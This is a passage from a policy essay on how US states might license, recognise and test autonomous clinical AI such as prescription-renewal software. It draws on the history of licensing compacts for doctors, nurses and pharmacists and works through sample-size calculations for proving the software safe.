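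If a doctor reviewed each prescription only very briefly, the AI would in practice be prescribing autonomously under the doctor's name. A doctor who approves 40 renewals an hour may catch an obvious mistake but is unlikely to notice that a patient's kidney function has changed. California's 2003 fines against online prescribers show that a medical board can punish this kind of prescribing, though only after patients have received the drugs.

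Utah's draft definition of meaningful review would exclude such hurried approvals, but most states have not defined the term. Until they do, signing off on AI decisions in bulk will probably be the most common way to get AI treatment to patients in states that have not approved it. It also attracts much less attention than a sandbox, because companies don't have to announce it and states don't have to publish the results.

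### Lenient states and large ones

When companies can move between jurisdictions, one common prediction is a race to the bottom, in which states weaken their rules to attract business, as some did for banks after *Marquette*. The opposite prediction, also common, is that strict rules spread. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state's strict limits on car emissions. California was too large a market for carmakers to give up, and building one car for everybody was often cheaper than building two versions, so strict rules spread beyond the state.

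Which prediction fits depends largely on whether the law of the seller's state or the buyer's state applies. Companies go where the rules are loosest if the seller's state governs, but have to satisfy the states with the most customers if the buyer's does. In health care, the patient's state governs, so large states should have more influence than lenient ones. California, Texas, Florida and New York together have about a third of the country's people.

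Tanner reports a related warning from Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI that companies facing "50 different hoops" may decide that smaller states are "not worth it". Suppose 5% of a state's residents each paid for four $4 renewals a year. That would bring in about $31 million in California and $470,000 in Wyoming. If testing and approval cost $500,000 per state, revenue would cover that within a week in California but not within a year in Wyoming. Small states therefore have a good reason to make approval cheap, which is consistent with Utah, Wyoming and Delaware all having sandboxes.

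But software is much easier to vary by state than a car. A company could let its program act alone for patients in Utah and send every California patient's case to a doctor. That weakens the California effect, because a strict rule in one state would not have to change the product elsewhere. It also means a small state with an unusual rule is more likely to lose the service than to influence it.

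States have shown little sign of a race to the bottom so far. Utah has the most pilots but is drafting stricter rules. Licensing bills in Idaho and Iowa, which would have allowed more than Utah does, failed.

The recognition clause in the Cicero Institute's model act could allow much of the state-shopping that the patient-location rule prevents. If ten states passed it, a company could get its first full licence in whichever of the ten had the easiest benchmarks, then apply for licences in the other nine, which would have few grounds to refuse.

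The nurse compact ties a nurse's multistate licence to the state where they live, so a nurse would have to move to another state to get a more lenient one. A company can register wherever it likes, so states that wanted to share approvals would need another way to stop it from choosing the most lenient state. They could assign each applicant to a state at random, or require every state in the group to use the same test.

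## Who sets the common standard that makes recognition possible?

Nobody yet sets a standard for clinical AI that several states accept. Doctors and nurses each got an interstate licensing compact only after every state had adopted a common examination for their profession. For nurses, the compact came about fifty years after the examination. This suggests that states want a common test before they rely on one another's decisions. Pharmacy is a partial exception, because state pharmacy boards were transferring licences decades before they had a national examination.

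### Doctors tried pacts first

Around 1900, groups of state medical boards signed pacts to accept one another's licences. The pacts covered only some states, their terms varied, and they never grew into a national system, partly because states licensed doctors by different standards. The West Virginia law that Dent broke, for example, let some doctors qualify on ten years' practice alone, and a state that examined every applicant had little reason to accept them.

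Reformers then turned to the medical schools. The American Medical Association (AMA) set up a council on medical education in 1904, which soon began inspecting and rating schools. In 1910 Abraham Flexner, an educator working for the Carnegie Foundation, reported on all 155 medical schools in the United States and Canada and found that many taught with hardly any laboratories or patients. State boards increasingly refused graduates of poorly rated schools. The United States had about 160 medical schools in 1906 and 85 in 1920.

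This made doctors from different states easier to compare. It also suited doctors who already had licences, because fewer schools meant fewer competitors. Five of the seven medical schools for Black students closed. Whoever writes the standard for AI could use it to keep rivals out too.

A common examination took much longer. The National Board of Medical Examiners, a private body, began offering a voluntary one in 1916 that states could accept in place of their own. The Federation of State Medical Boards introduced another in 1968. The United States Medical Licensing Examination replaced both in the 1990s. The doctors' compact issued its first licences in 2017 and admits only doctors who passed that examination, or a recognised equivalent, within three attempts.

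### Nurses had the test for fifty years

State nursing boards used to write and mark their own examinations. During the Second World War they needed to license nurses faster, so in 1944 they began drawing on a shared pool of test questions. By about 1950 every state used it, although each could set its own pass mark. A new national examination introduced a single pass mark in 1982.

Once states shared an examination, a nurse who moved could usually get a second licence without sitting another test. DePasquale and Stange may have found so little effect from the compact because the examination had already removed the largest barrier. The shared examination was not enough to bring every state into the compact, since many joined only after it required criminal background checks.

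### Pharmacists had the clearing house first

In 1904 state boards founded the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy to make licences transferable. Members agreed on minimum requirements for education and experience, and the association checked the record of each pharmacist who wanted to move. The boards kept writing their own examinations until the 1970s, when the association introduced a national one.

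So states can recognise one another's licences without a shared test if they agree on minimum requirements and have someone they trust to check the paperwork. But this didn't satisfy California, which made pharmacists from other states take its own examination until 2004, when it adopted the national one. California doubted the other states' standards most, and if anything persuaded it to accept them, it was the shared test.

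### Do people move more when the test is national?

In *Is Occupational Licensing a Barrier to Interstate Migration?* (2020), the economists Janna Johnson and Morris Kleiner used census survey data on 22 licensed occupations to compare moves between states with long moves within a state. Both mean finding a new home and probably a new job, but only a move between states requires a new licence.

People in occupations with state-specific examinations moved between states about 7% less than people in other occupations. People in licensed occupations with national examinations showed no such gap. Lawyers, whose examinations have traditionally varied by state, moved more after states agreed to admit one another's lawyers.

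The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. The 2017 working paper had estimated the gap at 36%. Occupations with state examinations also differ in other ways. Schoolteachers, for example, often lose part of their pension if they change states, which would discourage them from moving even if every state used the same test.

A shared test also does little to help recognition when states disagree about what the licence should allow. Nurse practitioners already have national certification examinations, but their compact has stalled.

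### Six candidates for an AI standard

A written examination like the nurses' would be nearly useless for AI, because almost any leading model would pass. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori et al., 2023) found that GPT-4, a general-purpose model, beat the pass mark on practice material for the doctors' examination by more than 20 points. A useful standard has to measure what software does with real patients. Six bodies or documents could supply all or part of such a standard.

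| Candidate | Who runs it | What it measures | Whose interests it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMA framework | The largest national association of doctors | Whether an AI system has earned a particular clinical task | Doctors, and patients who want one in charge |
| Model act's benchmark | A state licensing director, under a text from the Cicero Institute | Performance against a "reasonably prudent" clinician | AI companies, and patients who cannot get an appointment |
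| FDA clearance | The federal government | Safety and effectiveness for a stated use | Patients nationally, and companies that can afford the process |
| Coalition for Health AI | Hospitals and technology companies | How well an organisation tests, documents and monitors AI | Its members, who want one set of rules |
| Utah's outside evaluators | Reviewers working with the state | One company's results in one pilot | Utah's patients and officials |
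| Federation of State Medical Boards | The state medical boards | Doctors' competence; nothing yet for AI | The boards, on which doctors usually hold most seats |

None of these is a finished test that a second state could adopt tomorrow.

### A licence for a task or for a company

The AMA published its framework for AI that performs clinical functions on 13 October 2026. According to Healthcare Dive's *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (2026), it consists of four questions about which tasks an AI may perform, in which situations, and who is responsible for what it does. Nonalgorithmic quotes the framework's principle that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". A footnote defines licensure as permission for a system to work in a defined clinical capacity, "not licensure to practice medicine".

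The Cicero Institute's model act would license the company as a provider. If State A licenses a company, State B has to judge both the company and State A's whole system. If State A instead approves one task, such as renewing 150 named drugs for adults, State B only has to look at the evidence for that task. A licence for a task should therefore be easier to recognise, even though the AMA wrote its definition mainly to protect the meaning of a medical licence.

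The AMA has an obvious stake in who sets the standard. In its other framework, published in August with the Digital Medicine Society, it insists that doctors cannot be replaced, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). Its policy, which grew out of a Texas resolution, is that clinical AI must work within a physician-led team, as the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* reports. In *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, the AMA also promises to help develop standards for validating AI, but that promise concerns tools that advise a clinician. The October framework would give states good questions to ask about software that acts alone, but no threshold for deciding whether it passes.

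The model act comes closer to setting a pass mark. It requires the licensing director to publish benchmarks showing that the software does at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider" in the same or a similar specialty. The benchmarks may cover error rates, results for different patient groups and outcomes in real use. The director may also accept accreditation by an independent third party, which would allow something like the old inspections of medical schools.

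But "reasonably prudent" comes from malpractice law, where a court applies it after the event to one clinician and one patient, without a numerical threshold. To use it as a benchmark, a director would have to know how often careful clinicians make serious mistakes when they renew prescriptions, and then decide how far below average a clinician can fall and still count as prudent. Two honest directors could reach very different figures. Utah compares how often reviewers disagree with the software and with one another, which is a more practical start because both rates come from the same cases.

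The act's governance also favours approval. The governor appoints all nine members of the advisory board and can remove them at any time, and only four have to be clinicians. The Cicero Institute promotes the bill partly as a way to attract capital and companies. According to its summary, the medical board would verify the safety data, but the bill's August text gives that job to the licensing director. Nonalgorithmic, written by a physician, argues that the act's cap on damages, two-thirds rule and insurance provisions plainly serve AI companies. That is fair, but patients who wait months for an appointment also have an interest in approval.

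### Federal clearance and the industry's own standard

The FDA has already judged one autonomous AI against a fixed standard, as the states would need to do for the rest. Before it authorised IDx-DR, a test for diabetic eye disease, researchers tried the software on 900 patients in primary care clinics. They had decided beforehand that it must detect at least 85% of patients with the disease and correctly clear at least 82.5% of those without it. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff et al., 2018) reports that it detected about 87% and cleared about 91%.

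Every state could rely on that result without running its own trial. Prescription renewals are harder to test this way because the right answer is whatever a careful prescriber would do, and prescribers differ, whereas experts can agree on a reference reading of a photograph. The evidence behind FDA clearance also varies. Many devices are cleared by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a product already on the market, so a state should look at that evidence as well as the clearance itself.

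The Coalition for Health AI is working with states to avoid a patchwork of rules, its chief executive, Brian Anderson, told Tanner. He said people in the field recognise that a patchwork will slow things down, and that hospitals are "deeply concerned" about using agents where the risk is high. In 2025 the coalition published guidance on responsible use of AI with the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals. Accreditation gives the coalition a way to influence those hospitals without new laws, but much less influence over companies like Doctronic that sell directly to patients.

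The coalition includes both hospitals and technology firms, so its standards are unlikely to favour sellers alone. They may still favour large firms, which can spread the cost of documentation over more customers. Anderson himself says nobody knows how accurate the software has to be.

### The boards' own test

In all three professions, the state boards ended up owning or sharing control of the examination. Nursing boards own theirs through their national council, pharmacy boards through their association, and the Federation of State Medical Boards runs the doctors' examination jointly with the National Board of Medical Examiners. Because the boards help write the test, they have little reason to object to the results of applicants from other states.

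The federation, which also drafted the doctors' compact, therefore seems the natural body to write an AI standard. But its 2024 AI policy covers doctors who use the software and makes them responsible for the result. Some doctors do not want it to go further. *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026), submitted to the American Medical Association in March, asked for model laws that would prohibit the federation from enabling AI "providers" to get independent licences, which suggests that the sponsors thought such licences were possible.

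Utah may get there sooner. State of Utah's *AI in Clinical Medicine*, the slides for the medical board, lists the lack of any framework for competency, scope or oversight as a gap and assigns a new work group to review the evidence on each pilot. Stevens reported outside evaluators for the October pilots, which is an improvement on having the company's own doctors judge the results, as Doctronic first did. To make the evaluators' work useful in Arizona or Texas, Utah would have to publish the test cases, the definition of an error and the pass mark as well as the verdict.

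### How many cases are enough?

Suppose a state reviews 250 cases and finds no serious harm. If the true rate of serious harm is *p*, the chance that *n* independent cases all go well is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

At 95% confidence, the highest rate consistent with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%. For small rates, it is very close to 3 divided by *n*, or 1.2% with 250 cases.

So 250 clean cases are compatible with a rate as high as about one serious harm in every 83 renewals. At 100,000 renewals a year, that rate would seriously harm 1,200 people. If the 1,000 cases in phase two of the Doctronic contract were also clean, the upper limit would fall to 0.24%, or about one in 400. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean cases, or about 47,000 cases if one serious harm occurs among them.

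Doctronic completed fewer than 600 renewals in the first nine months of 2026. At that pace it would need more than 37 years to reach 30,000. Phase three would add cases faster, but doctors would check only 5–10% of them, so it would take 300,000 to 600,000 renewals to get 30,000 reviewed ones.

The calculation also assumes that every case carries the same risk and that the state learns of every harm. If 30,000 cases with no recorded harm included only 300 people with kidney disease, the harm rate in that group could still be 1%. If follow-up catches only half of the harms, the state needs about twice as many cases.

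A demand for zero harm can also block software that is as safe as doctors. Suppose doctors cause serious harm in one in 1,000 renewals, and a state requires 3,000 consecutive cases without serious harm to show that the software is at least as safe. Software exactly as safe as the doctors would have only a 5% chance of passing. A fairer test would compare the two side by side and allow for some harm in both groups, but it would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that software had doubled the rate to two in 1,000.

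States will rarely reach such numbers alone, and they can pool results only if they count the same things. Utah's slides list another gap, the lack of standard reporting for near misses, bias and adverse events. The model act counts a "serious risk of harm" as an adverse event, even if nobody was hurt. One state might record the 13 safety concerns in Doctronic's pilot as 13 events, while another might record none because doctors could stop those renewals in time. Every other part of a shared standard depends on a common definition of harm, which would cost almost nothing.

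This problem has not arisen with licensing examinations because they were never expected to measure rare harms. A nurse answers a hundred or so questions, and the state relies on years of supervised training for the rest of its evidence that the nurse is competent.

### Every update reopens the question

A nurse normally takes the licensing exam once, but a software update can invalidate an AI clinician's earlier test results. If version 3 handled 30,000 cases, those cases are evidence about version 4 only to the extent that the two versions behave alike. A company that updated its system every three months and restarted testing each time would need about 330 clean cases a day to reach 30,000 before the next update.

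It would take less work to rerun the old cases on each new version. Suppose version 4 gives the same recommendation as version 3 in 29,700 of 30,000 stored cases. Doctors would then need to review only the 300 that changed, which would take 25 hours at five minutes each. This would catch many faults, but not those that arise because version 4 asks patients different questions, since the stored answers are to the old ones. It also wouldn't test version 4 on drugs or patients that version 3 never handled. A state could partly address these gaps by limiting each new version to a few hundred patients for its first weeks.

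Federal law already has a model for agreeing such rules in advance. Since 2022 the FDA has been able to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. The company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what result counts as a pass. Once the plan is approved, it can make those changes without a new application. States could require the same plan and recognise it along with the approval, so that a change acceptable in one state would not need a new decision in the next.

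Somebody would also have to keep part of the test secret, because companies that saw the stored cases could train their software on them, and a high score would then mean very little. The nursing council protects its examination by keeping a large bank of questions and continually adding new ones. An AI equivalent would need new patient cases, clinicians to agree on the answers, and an owner that no company or profession controls. The boards paid for the nurses' bank largely from candidates' fees. An AI test would have only a handful of companies to charge, so the fees would have to be much higher or the states would have to pay.
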